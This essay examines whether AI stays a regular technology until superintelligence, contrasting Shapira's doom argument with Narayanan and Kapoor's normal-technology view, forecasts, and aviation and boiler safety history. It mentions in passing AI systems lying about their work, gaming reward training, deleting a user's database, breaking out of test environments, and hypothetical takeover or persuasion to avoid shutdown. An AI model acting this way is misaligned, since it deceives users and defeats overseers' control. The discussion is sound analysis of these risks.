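# Treating AI as a Regular Technology until It Becomes Superintelligent, and the Argument from Discontinuity

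## The claim and the argument for it in outline

Some people in the debate over AI risk hold that AI is a regular technology until it becomes superintelligent. They expect AI to remain useful, and its faults to keep getting fixed, as long as humans are more capable than it is. Once humans are no longer more capable, they think catastrophe is likely. The position looks odd from outside because it combines alarm about where AI is heading with enthusiasm for the AI already on sale. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, holds both attitudes strongly. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from June 2026, he put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 50%. He also said that if he were in hospital he would want "the absolute latest AI" to assist his doctors.

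He sees no conflict between the two statements. Whether they conflict depends on how far extrapolation (predicting a new case by continuing the pattern of past cases) works for AI.

### Shapira's statement of the view

Shapira largely agrees with optimists about current AI. He acknowledges failures, such as an AI system that deletes a user's database, but he loosely estimates that today's systems help people 99.99% of the time, and he sees no sign of rebellion. He thinks this is partly because of a convenient limit on what they can do. In mid-2026, an AI system would still eventually stop and wait for a person to give the next instruction. Nobody could tell one to make a billion dollars, managing human staff along the way, and then leave it alone.

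The missing ability is what Shapira calls outcome steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular result in the world, from start to finish, despite obstacles. He compares it to work in physics, which an engineer can reason about without knowing the design of the engine that does it. He believes people can reason about outcome steering in the same way, whatever kind of program does it. He expects AI to become better than humans at steering outcomes at some point, and he expects present trends to break there. When people ask him to show how those trends lead to disaster, he replies, "You can't extrapolate." He calls the path he predicts the Icarus curve, after the boy in the Greek myth who flew higher until the sun melted his wings.

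His 50% is the probability that humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held or, in a simpler version he also offers, that the future holds less value than the present. This is slightly different from extinction. Everyone dying would count, but so would a few people surviving with almost everything gone. He gives about 40% to such an outcome by the early 2030s, and 10% to a "foom" within a year or two. "Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. For comparison, he puts the risk of a nuclear war that returns humanity to the Stone Age at 1% a year. If his figures for AI are consistent, about four fifths of the danger he sees before 2050 falls in the next several years, as one would expect from somebody who thinks a single transition decides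 the outcome.

Nobody can check such numbers against a record of past extinctions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) mocked the practice by asking, when there are too many considerations to keep in mind, "why not just make up a number". Shapira defends it on the grounds that people who bet on unprecedented events have to use subjective probabilities, and that some of them do it well. But he allows for an error of tens of percentage points either way, regards 12% as a sane estimate, and says he chose a figure like 50% largely to distance himself from people who say 0.01%. His number is best read as "about as likely as not", with the weight placed on his reasoning.

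### The concepts the argument needs

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans, and human organisations, at almost every mental task. In a public debate at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira (2026) illustrated its scale by imagining somebody from the year zero meeting the human civilisation of 2046. He expects it within about ten years, though he would still call 2050 soon.

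Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. The term has had many meanings, so two groups of writers who disagree about AI's future defined it in a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They mean AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper.

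The argument depends on a threshold, the point at which AI is better than humans at steering events towards outcomes, so that humans can no longer overrule it. The threshold concerns the balance of power, whereas strong AGI and superintelligence are levels of skill. An AI system might match the best humans at everything and still lose a contest with governments that control its electricity supply. The gap between reaching that level of skill and crossing the threshold might be years or days, and much of the disagreement over the argument is about how long it would be.

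Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. A modern system consists of a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, so engineers cannot write those aims into it as they would write a rule into ordinary software. They train it instead. In the part of training that uses reward, the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm shifts the settings slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system behaves well on the kinds of task that earned the scores. But the score depends only on the behaviour, not on what produced it. Shapira compares the result to a student who gets an A by noticing the teacher's accidental hints and reading some answers off a reflection in a mirror. This student's exam paper looks the same as that of a student who has learned the subject.

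A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, is used across the whole economy and changes how organisations work. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in this group, and they stress that calling a technology normal does not mean its effects are small. A regular technology here means a tool that people keep control of, that spreads through society gradually, and whose faults people correct as they gain experience of it.

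### The argument in four premises

At LessOnline, Shapira divided his case into three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, humanity will not align the first superintelligences, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal balance among their competing owners. The reconstruction below draws on his interviews and debates to add the good years before superintelligence, which those claims leave out.

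1. While humans can correct AI, its problems get solved as those of other technologies did.
2. AI will cross the threshold.
3. After that, humans cannot correct it.
4. AI built by present methods would not by default care about human survival.

*Conclusion:* the benefits of AI rise until the threshold and then collapse.

Premise 1 supports only the rise, so someone who thinks that AI already does more harm than good could reject the premise and still fear the collapse. The premise explains why a good record does not reassure Shapira, since he predicts good news up to the last moment. For the same reason, a good record gives his forecast little support.

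Premises 1 and 3 concern the same process. Past technologies are a guide because people notice a fault, repair it and carry on, and premise 3 is the claim that this process stops. If human repair explains the trend, the trend should end where repair does, so the break at the threshold is not an arbitrary exception. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream from 16 June 2026, described the loss of control as a broken link between what people want and what the AI wants. He said that AI will copy itself and build new versions of itself from scratch, and he does not see how the link would last through so many changes when nothing naturally holds it in place.

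Premise 2 is a forecast that assumes people keep building, and that assumption matters a good deal to those who are most worried. In early 2026, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira asked Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, for his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Stewart settled on 75% overall, but he put it above 90% if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques. He said most of his optimism came from the possibility that nobody will build it.

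Premise 4 is needed to get from loss of control to catastrophe, because an AI that nobody could overrule might still govern kindly. The premise requires only that the AI be indifferent to people. Shapira borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, of an AI with the goal of turning the planet into a factory for space probes. Running the factory would heat the planet, perhaps enough to boil the oceans, and people would die as a side effect.

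Ishan, one of the challengers at LessOnline, disputed this premise. He argued that a new AI system starts blank, with no leaning towards killing or saving anyone, so there is no hostile default for training to cover up. When an AI coding assistant lies about its work, he said, the developers have rewarded the wrong thing by mistake. Shapira replied, without directly addressing the point about training, that the world will tend to end up with self-copying superintelligence, as the early Earth ended up with life, and that a single runaway system would be enough even if most systems were pleasant. His reply makes the danger depend less on what training usually produces and more on whether anybody can contain the exceptions, which is a question for premise 3.

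Shapira also takes seriously the opposite danger, that AI will faithfully obey its owners and one of them will be a terrorist. But he thinks a small early group of superintelligences might agree on a peaceful world order and keep out later rivals, so he puts most of his probability on the danger that the first ones won't care what humanity wants.

The collapse follows only if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is close to Shapira's figure. Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets 12.5%, close to the estimate he calls sane. Shapira does not say that he calculates this way, but the example shows how modest differences at each step can lead to a large difference in the final number.

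### What it means to treat AI as regular

"Treat AI as a regular technology" can be a forecast, a personal habit or a policy. As a forecast, it means expecting AI's benefits to grow and its faults to get fixed. As a habit, it means using AI wherever it helps, like any good tool. As a policy, it means letting developers build and sell more capable AI under the kind of rules other industries follow. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly use "normal" to describe AI now, to predict its near future and to prescribe how to treat it.

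Shapira accepts the forecast up to the threshold. He has also thoroughly adopted the habit, and uses Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, to maintain software with thousands of daily users. But he rejects the policy. The US government had just barred Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and Shapira welcomed the ban as proof that a government can stop an AI system, though he thought officials had handled it like a "clown show". When asked at what point AI progress should stop, he said he would keep every existing system and probably halt work on more capable ones that same day, and that he would be sorry to do it.

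This is consistent, because using an AI system is a decision about a machine that already exists, whose faults people have had time to find. Permitting the next one to be built is a decision about whether and when anybody reaches the threshold. A good record is a reason to trust the existing machine, but it is evidence about the next one only if we can still extrapolate that far, which Shapira denies. Someone could also consistently accept the optimistic forecast and the relaxed policy but refuse to use AI because they dislike the companies that sell it.

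### The main parties

The American debate over AI centres on the question "What kind of technology is this?", according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan. The parties to this argument agree more about today's AI than their reputations suggest.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares supply much of the case for premises 3 and 4. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in Shapira's paraphrase, that superintelligence built with today's training and alignment methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post of the same title about a draft of the book, found enough in it to want governments to be far more cautious. He was less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI's abilities and goals are independent in practice, and he suspected that physical bottlenecks would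 slow a takeover.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and superintelligence following soon after. Its forecasters agreed in Asterisk that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, though they said it might stop being one somewhat earlier. They expect progress to be fast but continuous, whereas Shapira expects a sudden break. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that an AI that does research better than the best humans will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

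Narayanan and Kapoor accept premise 1 and have a worked-out theory of why it holds. They also conceded in Asterisk that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. But they dispute premise 2. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a lecture given in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and argued that even self-improving AI would face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take ten to fifteen years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observed that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the belief that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles easily.

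Others expect superintelligence to arrive and to go well. Mike Israetel, a sports scientist who has debated Shapira more than once, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out, for practical reasons, why morality matters. A co-host of the June livestream agreed with Shapira about how powerful AI will become but expected it to widen humanity's prospects. The co-host also asked why the loss of control should trouble a farmer in Uganda who already has little control over the world.

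## What it means for AI to be a regular technology

Shapira more or less assumes that people will keep solving AI's problems for now. Narayanan and Kapoor reject his forecast of what comes later, but they have a theory of why people will do so. Most of the content of premise 1 comes from that theory.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they see today's AI as a tool and nothing like a separate species. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people and institutions still in charge. They also say that people should stay in control, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

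Narayanan and Kapoor offer their prediction as a median expectation, without probabilities, and don't try to predict beyond a world with much more advanced AI than today's. They compare themselves to somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. Like Shapira, they decline to extrapolate indefinitely. They disagree with Shapira about how soon the pattern might stop and whether anybody should act now on that possibility.

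### What "normal" includes

A normal technology can do great damage. Railways and the early internet both produced stock-market bubbles. Oil and telephone companies built monopolies, power looms ruined handloom weavers, and steam boilers exploded until engineers learned to make them safer. By this standard, a crash in AI shares, mass redundancies in some trades, or a run of early safety failures would be normal.

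Narayanan and Kapoor give the internet as an example in a May 2026 essay on government intervention. It enabled worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and for a while attackers had the advantage. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for people who reported vulnerabilities, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

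A normal technology can still be unpredictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, points out that most observers failed to foresee the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users' mental health, while the widely expected AI manipulation of elections had not happened. It also cites a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The guide describes this forecast as eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

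The word "normal" allows so much that the thesis is hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find it almost tautological. They regard it as a weak causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment gives people many chances to shape the result. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the natural objection that the word no longer fits if chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. The thesis would still be false if AI's effects came faster than people and organisations could adjust, or if people could no longer correct AI.

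### Why useful technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard distinction in the study of technology. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan split diffusion into an early stage, when people try the product within their existing routines, and a later stage of adaptation, when they change those routines.

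| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electromagnetism; alternating or direct current | Language models that can write code | Research |
| Products | Generators and electrical machines | Coding agents | Making a general ability dependable in a particular job |
| Early adoption | An electric generator in place of the steam engine | Programmers learning which work to hand over | Habits and skills |
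| Adaptation | A factory laid out around the production line | Perhaps software made to order for each team | Reorganisation, hiring, training and law |

The electrification of factories shows why the last stage takes so long. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a building through belts and gears. At first, owners who switched to electricity only replaced the steam engine with a generator, and they gained little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could deliver power anywhere in the building, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required differently designed factories, workers with more freedom to act, and new ways of hiring and training them. Each industry had to find out by experiment what worked. The economic historian Paul David, on whose study Narayanan and Kapoor rely, found that the benefits hardly showed in productivity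 statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF 2025) drew the same lesson for AI, finding that its effect on productivity was still modest and that getting the full benefit would take new ways of organising work.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns add to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals would behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether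 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require caution in areas like this.

This delay is part of the reason for premise 1. When a technology spreads slowly, people have more time to discover its faults while relatively few of them depend on it, and to fix those faults before the next version is widely used.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same friction slows the development of AI itself. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because they had to practice on real roads, where developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that if this pattern is general, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous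 one.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this in a 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that learning to drive doesn't require twenty years of data, since teenagers do it in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars developed slowly because their software learned inefficiently, and the group sees no reason why future AI should have the same weakness, or why its efficiency should stop at the human level. This argument seems right about driving, but it works less well for drug trials, where researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond no matter how quickly the researchers learn.

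### Average firms and the boldest users

The same reply disputes the theory of diffusion more directly. Its contributors, who include the doctor and well-known blogger Scott Alexander, argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT needs only a browser. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. They add that their forecast depends little on most of the economy and mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

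Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the answer depends on the survey question.

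Figures from 2026 support both sides, depending on the group of users. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. That is a lot of people for a young technology, but most of them are still in the early stage, trying it out in jobs that have changed little.

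AI companies are far ahead of the average firm in adopting AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that, by its own count, Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). This is what Alexander and his colleagues expected of AI companies, while the average firm's slower adoption fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. If reaching the threshold depends on what happens inside a few laboratories, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay it much.

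AI's effects on employment have also been small overall and larger in particular places. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he thought the economy of early 2026 was consistent with a normal technology because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing.

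Narayanan explains in his lecture why automating tasks need not eliminate jobs. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build and then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it, and AI has not reduced that part. Making work cheaper can also raise demand for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would nearly disappear within five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically.

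Young workers may be having a harder time. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused most of the gap, it did so within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is very fast compared with the electrification of factories. But the cause is uncertain. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics.

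The view that AI is a normal technology is compatible with job losses. Narayanan expects narrow technical jobs to suffer while jobs that need judgement survive. It would count against his view if displaced workers in many occupations had nowhere else to go, but that has not happened.

### The joint statement and its two readings

In July 2025 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* forecasters attended a two-day workshop. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to the joint statement that Narayanan, Kapoor, Carlini and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) published in Asterisk in November 2025.

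The statement describes the normal period that both sides expect before strong AGI. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. When it takes over part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. AI mostly works as a tool and cannot operate on its own for long. Industries hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust it.

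Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, which follows from the definition of strong AGI. When earlier technologies automated jobs, people could usually move to work that machines couldn't do, but strong AGI would be as good as people at learning the new work.

Both sides can say "normal before strong AGI", but Narayanan and Kapoor imagine that period lasting several decades, and the *AI 2027* forecasters imagine a few years. For Narayanan and Kapoor, strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system, and nobody can build it in a laboratory just by training larger models. It would need long experience of the real world, which limits how quickly it can be developed. Their theory would have failed if strong AGI arrived within ten years, but their framework might remain useful along the way if it arrived slowly. The *AI 2027* forecasters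 see present systems as early steps towards strong AGI, and in late 2025 their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of November 2026, that AI will probably outdo the best human researchers in 2027, leaves even less time.

They also differ on how clear the end will be. The *AI 2027* forecasters say normality might end somewhat before strong AGI, especially if there is a long interval between AI that matches top people at most jobs and AI that matches them at virtually all. That interval could contain serious upheaval without any moment when everybody agrees that normality has ended. The argument in the first section uses "until" as if normality ended at a single point, but the forecasters, whose position is closest to Shapira's, treat the end as a stretch of time.

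Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters all expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could eventually automate most mental tasks, much as machines now do most physical work, and they expect people to spend more of their time controlling AI and deciding what to use it for. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to resemble the internet only briefly before it becomes more important than any previous technology.

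### The statement's forecasts after a year

The joint statement also made testable forecasts, and results so far support the one about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The signatories thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for the leading models of 2025. One of these benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced it, the best score was 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

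Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a high score on such a test does not mean that AI can do the corresponding job. The history of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software faults, supports them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The *AI 2027* forecasters accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

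The statement's example of an everyday task was booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. None of the signatories would have been much surprised if AI still could not do this reliably at the end of 2029. They had in mind a system that sometimes gets lost on the website, fails to book anything and then lies about it, which a human travel agent would hardly ever do. AI can already attempt the task, since personal agents that can browse, send email and make purchases are now on sale. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its version, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*.

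An agent's accuracy doesn't show how reliable it is. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it close to useless without supervision. Narayanan said in a July talk that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. When the team measured reliability separately, using models from three leading companies over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. We can't tell from sales of agents whether that has changed since.

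The statement said that during the normal period, before strong AGI, AI would be unable to operate on its own for long. This part of its description already looks wrong, because AI can now work for days without having reached strong AGI. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or the logs. But they also accepted it as further evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a clearer case, in which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

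### Mathematics and open-ended research

The signatories also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, that forecast looks wrong, because AI has solved famous open problems. These include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, for which a proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. Other AI work has translated known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Examples are the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages that the company Axiom Math's agents translated in 24 days, according to its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026).

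One can defend the forecast by stressing the word "independently", since people still choose the problems and direct much of the work, or by saying that mathematics is not science. Both defenses weaken the claim that AI is a regular technology, because few people in 2025 would have called solving the Riemann hypothesis an ordinary use of a tool.

Narayanan has a better explanation, which is that AI is much stronger on verifiable tasks, where somebody can check the answer, than on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep what works. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking.

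His group tested the open-ended side in 2026. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes how the team took the main research questions from two then-unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers raised problems, they added caveats and carried on, and they finished with over half the budget for AI use unspent.

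Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these limitations, along with their own well-known position in the debate. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the test, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and, in a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to R&D World.

Still, the failures are informative because they were failures of judgement about what to pursue, which a better ability to prove theorems might not fix. Narayanan's other evidence has weakened more. In July he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of insight in science, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow domains. The Riemann hypothesis result has since added a major exception.

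### Forecasting and persuasion

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also expected AI to gain no clear advantage at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The argument about forecasting is that chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Suppose an event has a 70% probability given everything that anyone could know. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who correctly says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and no intelligence can improve on that without new information. A team that says 75%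 will average 0.2125, so even a perfect machine could beat it by only 0.0025 on average. Chess has no comparable limit, because chance plays no part in it and players who calculate more keep finding better moves.

This proves that a floor exists, but whether trained people are close to it is a factual question. Alexander and his colleagues object that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be a coincidence if they were near the best possible performance. A team that said 50% in the example would average 0.25, which leaves a machine much more room to improve on them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the 2025 guide that human ability comes more from learning and tools than from biology, and that better AI will also make human forecasters better.

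That answer weakens the prediction, because a team that may use the AI it is competing against can hardly do much worse than the AI. A proper test would compare a leading model with trained forecasters who have only simple tools, on many questions about future events. Mathematical proofs and benchmark scores cannot replace this test, since skill alone can solve those problems.

Persuasion matters more than forecasting for the argument about the threshold, because an AI that could talk people into acting against their own interests might talk them out of switching it off. The prediction is also less well supported for persuasion, because nothing limits how persuasive a speaker can be as definitely as chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election.

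### How regular AI is at the end of 2026

Narayanan said in July that the evidence so far was very consistent with his framework. He is right about the spread of AI through ordinary workplaces. But he also said that adaptation, the slow final stage, had not really started, even among software engineers. His most distinctive prediction is that this stage will take decades, and that prediction has barely been tested. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that although the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, this doesn't imply that AI is continuous with past technologies.

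AI is also less regular in its dangers than in its benefits. Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs were normal but thought its risks were not, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. A company has to reorganise before it gets the full benefit of AI, but a criminal can use it at once. They are still confident that misuse can be managed, because they think defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find software vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence. That is a reasonable precedent, but it is little help in predicting whether schools and small hospitals will be able to afford the defence in time.

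AI is still a regular technology in the respect that matters most to premise 1, which is that people decide when to train and release it and can withdraw it when it goes wrong. This holds even though some systems broke out of their test environments in 2026. AI also spreads like a regular technology, but its abilities grow unusually fast, and it can now do more between one human decision and the next.

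Slow adoption cannot settle which side is right, because the *AI 2027* forecasters expected it too. The two sides disagree about whether AI can take over AI research, and most of the economy could look ordinary until shortly before that happened. Narayanan and Kapoor now treat this disagreement as a question to investigate. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, whose first agenda item is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

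## Extrapolation from past technologies: do problems get solved?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a theory of why people will have time to correct AI. A simpler argument for optimism relies only on the historical record. People have adopted many dangerous technologies, survived, and become much better off. Critics warned about railways, electricity, pesticides and genetic engineering, often insisting that this time was different. Each time, people found the worst faults, dealt with them and kept the benefits. World life expectancy rose from about 30 years in 1800 to over 70 today, the same period in which people adopted most dangerous machines and chemicals. If the harms had been growing faster than people could handle them, life expectancy should have fallen. Each generation also has better tools for fixing problems than the one before.

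The optimistic induction is the prediction that people will solve the next problem because they solved the earlier ones. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb, gave a guarded version in 1955, when he wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through" (quoted in Nielsen (2024), *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues more firmly that no past transition broke completely with what came before and that the disruptive ones "eventually became governable".

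### Aircraft and boilers

Commercial flying has one of the best records of improving safety. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to *Study*, an MIT News report on work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The risk halved roughly every decade and kept halving after engineers had fixed the easy faults. In the United States, regulators set out in the late 1990s to cut the fatality rate by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2019) found that the risk of death per flight on US airlines fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

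Aviation improves this way because a crash destroys one aircraft and leaves evidence. Investigators work out the cause, and regulators can then order a change to every aircraft of the same type. But knowing the remedy is not enough, since in 2018–22 the countries with the weakest records still had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best. The trend also covers only accidents and deliberate attacks. It leaves out the deaths caused by Covid-19 spreading on aircraft, which Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated at about 4,760 between March 2020 and December 2022.

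Steam boilers took much longer to become safe. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how often steamboat boilers exploded on the western rivers of the United States. Their yearly figures average 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.009 in 1847–51 and 0.002 in 1856–60.

Most of the early improvement came from craftsmen making small changes. Boilers usually exploded at or near a dock, because the pump that fed them water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. A separately powered pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", solved this problem. Research also helped. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a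 boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838, under which boat owners paid the inspectors. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from it. An 1852 law required yearly boiler pressure tests, and explosions then fell well below the earlier trend.

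By the same estimates, each mile of river travel became roughly eight times safer between the late 1820s and the late 1850s, but traffic grew so quickly that deaths from explosions rose from about 18 a year to about 80.

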